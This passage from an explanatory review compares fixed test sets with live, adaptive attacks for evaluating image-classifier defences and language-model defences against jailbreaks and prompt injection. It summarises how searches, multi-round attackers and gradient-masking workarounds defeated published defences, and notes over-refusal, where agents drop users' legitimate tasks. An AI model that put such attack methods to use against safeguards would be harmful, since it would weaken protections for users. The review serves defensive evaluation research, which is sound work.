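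Wrong labels don't necessarily change rankings much. In the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the images had only wrong labels. Guo rescored the images that contained an ImageNet object, accepting only the objects annotators had found in them. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for some answers and lost it for others that had matched wrong labels. None of the top ten models moved by more than two places.

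### Repairs

The simplest fix is to report scores on the unfiltered pool as well. In the 1,000-text example, readers would see both 58% and 18% and know that the filter caused the difference. Unlike the filtered score, the pool score can serve as an upper bound on robust accuracy if the pool covers every input. The filtered set can still be used as a hard subset. To report both scores, whoever compiles the set must keep the discarded examples and have people check their labels too, which costs more.

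Source models should be left out of the main ranking or listed separately with a note. Phang and colleagues advise against using a filtering model to measure how hard its own set is. Li recommends that compilers name the panel members and their model families, state the exact filtering rule, and keep each member's result on every item. Readers can then see which of the compared models are related to a source model.

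A compiler who wants to rank source models can filter again without the model under test. *FinExam-10K* (2026) uses 17 models to sort financial exam questions by difficulty. When it reports one model's score on hard questions, it calculates difficulty from the other 16. Each model is therefore tested on a slightly different set of hard questions, and a closely related model may still have influenced the selection.

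Leaving out the whole source family, as Zhang and colleagues did when they checked Jailbreak Distillation for bias, would also address the effect of related models. Adding more source models only partly fixes the problem. In Li's experiments, a larger panel reduced the penalty from a model's own vote, but not the extra penalty from having related models on the panel.

People have to check labels to find the wrong ones. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong.

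Checking labels can remove most of a set. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, and 36 other models averaged 22% on them. Only 444 of the photographs were judged in both relabellings to show the labelled object and nothing else that counted. The same models averaged 44% on those, so the checked set was still hard, but about half of the original errors had come from wrong labels. Where people truly disagree about an item, Phang and colleagues suggest having models predict the range of human answers instead of scoring them against the majority.

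No improvement to a filter guarantees that the examples it keeps will stay hard for later models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports on legal multiple-choice questions that had passed a filter meant to remove those a model could answer from the options alone. Without seeing the questions, one model scored no better than chance, but a stronger model beat chance. Similarly, a transferability filter shows only that the examples fooled the source models, so whoever compiles the set has to test later models to find out whether it is still hard.

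## Did image defences that passed a compiled set survive direct attack?

Most image defences that passed a compiled set did not survive direct attack. In a 2017 competition, the largest early trial of a compiled set, the winning defence averaged 95% accuracy on images from all the submitted attacks. Within seven months, two groups had attacked the same design directly and reduced its accuracy to zero. The main exceptions are models trained on strong adversarial examples, which have lost only a few percentage points of accuracy under better attacks.

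### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised the competition for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams could submit attacks, programs that altered photographs, or defences, programs that classified them. Kurakin and colleagues, who describe the event, wanted attackers who were independent of the defenders, because researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attacks to test it and may not anticipate the one that would defeat it. The organisers considered a competition less conclusive than a proof, but much closer to real conditions than a designer's own test.

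They collected 5,000 photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset and kept them secret. The final round had two stages.

1. Each attack altered every photograph. The most it could change any pixel was 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the organisers trimmed anything larger.
2. Each defence classified all the altered photographs and earned a point for every correct label. Its score was the share of the available points that it won.

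The attacks ran first, without access to the defences, so every defence faced the same fixed set of altered photographs. Teams submitted 107 defences, 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong label, and 65 meant to cause a specific one. The organisers excluded attacks that crashed or ran out of time, and the published totals imply that the remaining 145 produced 725,000 altered photographs.

| Team | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its most damaging attack |
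|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Averaging over 145 attacks hid serious weaknesses, because a defence that failed completely against one attack lost only 0.7 points. Under the strict scoring method, the winner would have scored at most 11.8%. The best result in the last column belonged to the team in 24th place. The fixed set therefore already contained strong evidence against the winner, but the official ranking didn't use it.

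### How the winner worked

TsAIL's defence was a denoiser, a neural network that cleans an image before an ordinary classifier receives it. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes a first version trained to reproduce the original image pixel by pixel. That version removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified the remainder from layer to layer until the label changed.

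They therefore trained the denoiser on what the classifier makes of the image. If $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the cleaned version of its adversarial copy and $f_l$ the classifier's output at a late layer $l$, the training reduces

$$\lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert.$$

The cleaned images had more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. The denoiser worked partly by adding noise that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. For the competition, the team gave each of four classifiers its own denoiser and averaged their outputs.

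Liao and colleagues tested their denoiser on ImageNet photographs with a pixel limit of 4. An undefended classifier got 14.5% of the adversarial images right. With the denoiser it got 75.2% right, close to its 76.2% on clean images. They called these attacks "white-box" but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term. They had attacked the classifier without its denoiser, so their test used a fixed set with the undefended classifier as its source model.

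### Attacking the denoiser directly

Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network. Gradients can pass through both, so an ordinary gradient attack could search for changes that would survive the denoising. With pixel changes limited to 2, the defended model got 75% of the transferred images right and none of the images from the direct attack. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the released code and models with a limit of 4. Using an existing attack without modification, they also reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label every time.

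Neither group used the competition's photographs, so 95.3% and 0% are not a controlled before-and-after comparison. Uesato and colleagues do report a controlled comparison, in which accuracy was 75% and 0% for the same model under the same limit. They found similar drops for other defences that process the image before classifying it. CIFAR-10, in the last row of the table, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

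| Defence | Test | Accuracy on transferred images | Accuracy under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning denoiser | ImageNet, limit 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, limit 2 | 36% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, limit 2 | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which makes images more typical | CIFAR-10, limit 8 | 75% | 10% |

The competition's runner-up was based on random resizing, combined with a specially trained classifier. Uesato and colleagues tested the resizing alone and attacked it by following the average gradient over many random sizes. They also tested a detector that flagged 99.7% of the adversarial images made without knowledge of it, but none of those made by an attacker who took it into account.

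The competition's result was still informative about attackers with limited knowledge of the model or its defence. Liao and colleagues argue that attackers of practical systems rarely have the model's parameters, and Uesato and colleagues accept that the denoiser was real progress against attackers who don't know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker would expect a defence and try to get around it, and that many earlier defences already withstood attackers who didn't. They add that, in their experience, defences that fail when the attacker has the parameters tend to fail without them too. This last point matters more for the competition, because its attackers knew they would face some kind of defence.

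### When the direct attack is the weak one

A direct attack can also make a model look much more robust than it is, often because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. For example, if the defence rounds pixel values, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to alter the image. Kurakin and colleagues warn that such models are highly vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from other models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes attacks designed to get around gradient masking. These attacks defeated six published defences completely and one partially.

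Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that masking can come from something as trivial as the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes which label comes first, so it can't remove an adversarial example. But it does change the gradient of the usual training loss. In a model with two labels, that gradient is proportional to

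$$1 - p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct label and $m$ is that label's lead over the other. A lead of 2 gives about 0.12. If the scores are 100 times larger, the lead is 200 and the result is about $10^{-87}$, which a computer will in practice treat as zero.

Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradients of one published CIFAR-10 model were zero for this reason. The usual gradient attack left the model with 79.7% accuracy, barely below its 81.3% on clean images. An attack that uses no gradients reduced its accuracy to 48.0%, and a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.2%. The model's designers had reported 43.2% themselves, so they had not been misled.

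Training can also cause masking unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared two image classifiers trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack with ordinary versions of the same networks. A single-step attack calculates the gradient once and takes one large step. The table gives accuracy (%), calculated from the paper's error rates, with a pixel limit of about 16.

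| Model | Clean images | Single-step direct attack | Most damaging transferred attack | Single-step direct attack after a random step | Two-step direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 | 20.0 | 13.7 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 35.2 | 41.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 | 43.7 | 30.1 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 |

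Every direct attack did more damage than the transferred ones to the ordinary models, but the single-step attack did less damage than the transferred ones to the adversarially trained models. A thorough direct attack would have done at least as much damage as the transferred images, because they obeyed the same limit and the attack could have found them. The adversarially trained networks had learned to distort the gradient close to each training image, which made the single-step attack fail without removing most of the adversarial examples.

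Tramèr and colleagues avoided the distortion by taking a small random step before calculating the gradient. This cut the adversarially trained Inception v3 model's accuracy to 35.2%, compared with 59.2% on transferred images. The attack lowered accuracy more than calculating the gradient twice did, which means that the gradient right next to the image was a worse guide than a random direction.

An evaluator would have reported 73.4% for this model using only the single-step attack, and 59.2% using only transferred images. The transferred images revealed adversarial examples that the first direct attack had missed, and the better direct attack then found many more. Running both tests is therefore useful even when the evaluator cares only about the lower figure.

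Gradient masking also makes a model a poor source for a fixed set, because examples made on it fool other models less often. Inception v4 classified 60.8% of single-step examples correctly when they were made on the ordinary Inception v3 model, and 68.9% when they were made on the adversarially trained version.

### A model that led the first round

To prevent gradient masking, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples made on other, already trained models to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. This method, ensemble adversarial training, raised Inception ResNet v2's accuracy under the most damaging transferred attack from 65.5% to 73.0%, but it didn't make the models robust to the stronger direct attacks.

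The same model entered the first practice round of the 2017 competition and came first of 70, with 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so attackers could work on it directly. Two months later it was the organisers' baseline in the final round, where it averaged 77.3%, compared with the winner's 95.3%, and classified only 1.9% of images correctly under its most damaging attack. Publication doesn't account for the whole drop, because the photographs were new and attacks had improved generally. Still, the same defence's score on a set compiled in August was a poor guide to its score on one compiled in October.

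### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a direct attack that worked well without an expert adjusting it to each defence. Their suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks under the strict scoring method. Two follow gradients and set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a measure of error that rescaling the scores doesn't affect. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The last tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

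Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.3% to zero. They reported that most papers on defences had relied on a single gradient attack or a weaker version of it. The drops therefore came mainly from using better direct attacks, not from replacing fixed sets.

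Adversarial training held up when the training attack took many steps instead of one. The best-known such model for CIFAR-10 had a reported accuracy under attack of 47.0%, and AutoAttack reduced it only to 44.0%. Uesato and colleagues had earlier tried an attack without gradients on a similar model. For only 0.2% of images, it succeeded where the gradient attack had failed, which is good evidence that the model wasn't masking its gradients.

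Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack for RobustBench, their public ranking of image defences. They exclude models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that behave randomly and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks often fail on such models even when they aren't robust. These rules would exclude the competition's runner-up but could admit the winning denoiser, which is deterministic and has usable gradients. RobustBench also has no closing date, whereas a competition can include only defences that exist by its deadline.

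AutoAttack can still be too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence that had scored well against it because of gradient masking. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models with a denoising network in front that keep 80% to 90% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, although other attacks can break them completely. The 2017 denoiser failed immediately against the same kind of gradient attack. Both 2024 designs are differentiable, so an evaluator can't rule out masking by checking for that property.

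### Transferred attacks on recent defended models

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) collected 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench. The researchers attacked each one directly with AutoAttack, then used nine attacks to transfer examples to most of them (66 and 17) and to undefended models. Their main finding is that an attacker should use a defended source model against a defended target and an undefended source model against an undefended target. The table gives average accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under one of the strongest attacks.

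| Images | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.0 | 87.7 |
| Made on an undefended source | 14.5 | 84.3 |
| Made on a defended source | 70.2 | 70.5 |

Adversarial images made on an undefended model severely reduced the accuracy of other undefended models but lowered that of defended models by only 3.4 points. The defended models lost 17.2 points when the images were made on a defended model instead. With undefended sources, none of the nine attacks lowered the defended models' accuracy by more than 4.6 points, so a set compiled only from such sources would have understated the possible loss by a factor of nearly four. On ImageNet, the largest loss rose from 3.7 to 8.1 points when the source was defended. Fenaux and colleagues say that existing benchmarks of transferred attacks use only undefended sources.

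Even the better sources probably leave a large gap between accuracy under transferred attack and accuracy under direct attack. The defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 70.5% accuracy under the most damaging transferred attack. The top model in RobustBench's 2021 ranking kept 66.6% under direct attack with the same pixel limit, and most models on the list scored lower.

The direct scores didn't predict which defended models would be good sources of adversarial examples. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten models across the range of AutoAttack results and used each as a source against the others. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the source's own robustness and the damage its examples did was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

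Fenaux and colleagues also ask whether designers should hide whether a model is defended, since an attacker who knows can choose a matching source. They model this as a game in which the designer decides whether to deploy a defended model and the attacker chooses the source. Revealing the designer's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the advantage was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but that secrecy helps the designer very little here, because the attacker nearly always does best by assuming the model is defended.

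## How do language-model defences score on fixed prompts and under live attack?

Many language-model defences stopped nearly all attacks in their designers' own tests but failed against most attacks that other researchers aimed directly at them. These gaps are hard to interpret because the live tests often also allowed more tries, used a stronger attack or picked more vulnerable cases.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else plants instructions in material the model reads while working for an honest user. The figures for both are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence. Researchers tend to call any attack adaptive if it is refined using the model's replies, even if nobody changed it to suit the defence.

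### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, bank payments and travel bookings. According to *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 test cases. The team compared one of AgentDojo's fixed attack templates with an automated search, in which a language model revised the planted text after seeing how the agent responded. The search ran on 80 cases, with up to 800 tries on each.

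AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, according to its designers. The search succeeded 96% of the time. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that only change the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with the fixed attack to above 95% with the search.

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting used on top of Meta SecAlign, which on its own let through only 5% of the fixed attacks in the same tests. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary model, neither prompting defence helped much even against the fixed attacks. The table gives attack success rates (%) for two models and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with each defence.

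| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |
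| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |

The first row has no defence, yet the gap between the two tests is as large there as in most of the other rows. Much of the gap therefore comes from the search being a stronger attack in general. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, so the zeros below it don't show whether the defences work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on the undefended model, so every defence added to that model appeared highly effective.

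Comparing each defence with the undefended model under the same search shows more clearly what the defence contributes. Spotlighting made almost no difference to Gemini but cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. PIGuard, a classifier that flags planted instructions, was the only defence to lower the rate on Gemini by more than 11 percentage points, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

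Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. These defences would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen cases, whatever the planted text contained, though they limit which tasks the agent can do. The results therefore don't show that every type of defence fails under live attack.

More than 500 people also attacked these systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the competitors and the search tried, the search succeeded in 69% with one run at each, and at least one competitor succeeded in every one. Of the three competitors who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The competitors' 100% therefore shows what a large group of attackers can do together, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent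 runs would help the search too.

### Different cases for the two tests

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, Lipeng He and colleagues tested seven existing defences on two small models, using five kinds of fixed template and six live attacks. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the fixed templates and the highest among the live attacks. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed templates and 41.8% for live attacks on Qwen3-4B, and about 12% and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B.

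The table gives the figures (%) for Qwen3-4B. RETA, in the last row, is the defence that He and colleagues propose themselves.

| Defence | Worst fixed attack | Worst live attack | Average of fixed attacks | Average of live attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 10.3 | 27.9 |
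| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 20.8 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 3.3 | 33.8 |
| Meta SecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| RETA | 3.3 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The fixed templates ran on 420 AgentDojo cases, but the live attacks ran on only 40 of them because they were expensive. Those 40 were chosen because a simple fixed attack had already succeeded on them when the model had no defence. This makes the live attacks' success rates higher than they would be on all 420 cases, and the paper doesn't report how often the fixed templates succeeded on the 40.

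The effect of this selection could be large. The worst template succeeded against PIGuard on 24 of the 420 cases (5.7%). If 20 of those were among the chosen 40, the template's success rate there would be 50%, the same as the worst live attack's. Such an overlap is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. Running the fixed templates on the same 40 cases would show how large the effect is and would take little extra work.

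Scoring each defence by its worst attack also widens the gap. With 40 live cases, each case moves the rate by 2.5 points, so the highest of six live results is more likely to be high by chance than the highest of five results on 420 fixed cases. If we use each defence's average instead, the mean for the seven defences is 12.9% on fixed prompts and 23.9% under live attack, a gap of 11 points instead of 20.

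Other figures suggest that the live attacks were weak. The 40 cases were chosen because at least one simple fixed attack had beaten the undefended model on each, but the best live attack beat it on only 23. The choice of cases therefore made the live attacks' success rates look higher, while the attacks' weakness made them look lower, and the averages don't show which effect was larger.

The change in the defences' ranking is better evidence that the fixed test was misleading. On fixed templates, PIGuard looked much safer than Prompt Sandwiching. Under live attack, PIGuard's worst result was 50.0%, compared with 27.5% for Prompt Sandwiching, and on average PIGuard did no better than no defence. Both defences faced the same 40 cases, so selection could explain the reversal only if it favoured one over the other.

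RETA trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. It had the lowest average attack success rates under live attack, 2.9% on Qwen and 3.8% on Llama. With RETA, Qwen still completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% without a defence. Its worst result was 7.5%, or 3 of 40 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. The six attacks succeeded seven times on Qwen, so strict scoring, which counts a case as a failure if any attack succeeds, would give between 7.5% and 17.5%, depending on how many successes were on the same case.

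RETA clearly did better than the other defences against these attacks, but a stronger attack might succeed much more often against it. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded at most 25% of the time here, compared with 96% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because the version they tested used a much larger model. But their search also had up to 800 tries per case, while the most successful attack used by He and colleagues had 200.

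### Changing only the number of rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing different cases. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as reviewing expenses or sorting support tickets, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each acted as both attacker and defender. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 battles.

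In each battle, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues rescored the recorded battles as if they had ended after fewer rounds. The table gives the percentage of battles that attackers had won by each cutoff.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
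|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

An evaluator who stopped after one round would have found all three models almost perfectly secure. The overall rate was still rising at round 15, where testing stopped because of cost, so the last row isn't an upper limit. GPT-5.4 had a lower rate than Opus after three rounds and a higher one after 15, though chance could easily explain the final difference.

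More rounds give the attacker both more tries and more chances to learn. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios in which every attacker had 15 tries, but only some could see what had happened on earlier tries. Attackers with feedback won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none. This is good evidence that learning mattered more than repetition in these scenarios. However, 11 of the 13 wins came from one attacker, Opus, so other attackers may gain less from feedback.

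During development, Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably also made the extra rounds more useful. All the cut-offs use the same scenarios, so the comparison is fair within the benchmark, but the rise from one round to 15 could be smaller on tasks without this adjustment.

The first round also doesn't use a fixed set, because the attacker writes a new prompt for each battle. In a separate experiment that was closer to a fixed-set test, Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and ran them three times on each of the three models. The saved inputs succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the model they were made for, and in 11.8% on the other two. Some replays failed even on the original model because a model can respond differently to the same input.

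How well the saved inputs transferred depended heavily on which model they were made on. Inputs that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A fixed set made on Gemini would have made GPT-5.4 look very robust. Ball and colleagues found a similar pattern with adversarial suffixes, which transferred better when they were made on the model that was harder to attack.

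Live results depend on the set-up too. In the main experiment, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini won 12.1% and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. In another small experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a real attacker could start a new session for every attempt.

### When refusing more looks like robustness

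In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. The first version, from June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1. The fixed test applied six templates to every request. The strongest live attack was a search that revised its prompts over up to three steps. The table gives success rates (%) from the revision, which has no fixed-template result for Fable 5.1.

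| Model | Fixed templates, per attempt | Live search, per request | Live search, among prompts the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.17 | 8.52 | 10.1 |
| Fable 5 | 0.04 | 5.02 | 9.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 8.75 | 12.1 |

For Opus 4.8, the success rate of live attacks is 50 times that of fixed attacks, but the two rates have different denominators. The fixed test counts each request six times, once per template, while the live search counts it once, however many prompts it tries. The fixed attacks succeeded on at most about 1% of requests, the figure if every success was on a different request. Per request, the live search was therefore at least eight times as successful.

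Fable 5 looks considerably safer than Opus 4.8 in the third column and about the same in the fourth. The difference between them falls from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4 when the prompts they refused are left out, so Fable 5's advantage came almost entirely from refusing more often. Refusing a harmful request is the right response, so this does protect users, but it doesn't show that Fable 5's answers are safer when it doesn't refuse. Because a model that refused everything would score zero on both tests, readers also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

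If an agent responds to a prompt injection by refusing to act, the user's legitimate task goes undone. He and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the agent finished the user's task during an attack. Under live attack, RETA on Qwen did so in 55.8% of cases, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign, which let more attacks through. RETA's designers found that it sometimes rejected information it needed for the user's task.

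Learning from refusals seems to have mattered less in attacks on the Claude models than in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues. Franco found that most of the search's successes came in the first or second step. In the June version, a method that rewrote each request once, without seeing any reply, succeeded on 3.67% of requests to Opus 4.8. That is more than three times the highest rate the six fixed templates could have reached together, so a prompt written for a particular request can be much more effective than a template, even without feedback.

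A stricter judging rule probably explains at least part of the fall in the search's success rates between the June version and the revision. In the June version, a success needed votes from two of three judge models, and the rates were 11.51% for Opus 4.8 and 6.10% for Fable 5. The revision required four of five votes, and the rates were 8.52% and 5.02%.

### How much of the gap is adaptation?

The most direct measurement of adaptation to a defence is in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where Nasr and colleagues attacked Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON. The fixed template succeeded 23% of the time. A live search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% with a full description of it. About 53 of the 72 percentage points gained came from using a live search, with its many tries and its feedback, and 19 came from the description. This is one defence on one model,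 so the split could be quite different elsewhere.

The attacker's budget can also greatly affect a model's score. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget, with the same attacking model. The drop reflects both the additional attempts and what the attacker learned from the extra feedback.

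Giving an attack more tries doesn't always help much. The search that Nasr and colleagues used usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries. When it succeeded against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 13. The 800-try limit therefore can't be the main reason for the large gap they found on that model between fixed prompts and live attack, though even 13 tries is a big advantage over a single template.

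Repeated attempts matter most in the results for human attackers. In the competition, no more than 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on any of the six models tested. But together, the competitors beat every combination that the search also tried, so a low success rate per submission doesn't mean a low success rate per case.

Case selection is the main problem in the comparison by He and colleagues, and how much it affects their results is unknown. It can't explain the rise across rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*, because the cases stay the same. Nor can it explain most of the gap between the fixed templates and the search for the Claude models, because both covered all 7,826 requests.

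A live attack can also do worse than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* found a few such cases, mostly with weak defences. They occurred because every new injection had to differ from the ones the attack started with, so the attacker couldn't reuse a prompt that already worked. Pooling the results of both tests, as with classifiers, would correct for this.

Sometimes a live attack fails without testing the defence properly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, tried an attack that learns from its successes, but the attack succeeded too rarely to have anything to learn from. The paper doesn't present this result as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to attacks prepared without access to the defended model.

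Some defences hold up under live attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used a filter in ordinary program code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is much stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on a fixed set, but it applies to a narrow task. Code can search a response for a secret it already knows, but a rule that recognises every harmful action an agent might take is much harder to write.

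## Which test says more about attacks a defence has not seen?

The answer depends on what is new about the attack. A fixed set can show how well a defence copes with new kinds of attack, provided the defence's designers never worked with those kinds. Only a targeted attack can show how well it copes with an attacker who adapts to it. A single targeted attack method gives little evidence about other methods, even when the evaluator runs it afresh on the defended model.

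### Three ways for an attack to be new

A spam filter trained on messages that one program has misspelled might have to generalise in three ways.

- **New inputs:** the same program misspells messages that weren't in the training data.
- **New kinds of attack:** someone swaps synonyms or inserts invisible characters instead.
- **A responding attacker:** someone watches which messages the filter blocks and keeps changing the text until one gets through.

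If a designer splits a fixed set at random into training and test examples, the test covers new inputs but not new attacks, and even the inputs may be too similar to those in training. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, used a released collection in which all the prompts from one attack contained the same request and differed mainly in the string added to it. A detector could have done well on them by recognising the request, so the study combined the same attack with 850 different requests.

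To test a defence against new kinds of attack, evaluators group attacks that work in similar ways into families and withhold whole families from the defence's designers. They can use saved examples from these families or run the attacks again to generate new ones.

### The distracting sentence that moved

In an early example, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their attack added a final sentence that looked like an answer but was about something else, so the correct answer stayed the same.

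Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with an extra sentence at the end that contained a false answer. Its score under this attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. It scored 75.1 on unaltered paragraphs, so the defence seemed to work. Jia and Liang then moved the extra sentence to the start and used a different list of false answers. The retrained system scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for the original system. They concluded that the retrained system had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

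The misleading score of 70.4 came from a weak targeted attack, which tried up to five sentences on the system under test and kept the most damaging. Running the attack afresh didn't expose the problem, because it could only put sentences in the position that the system had learned to associate with them.

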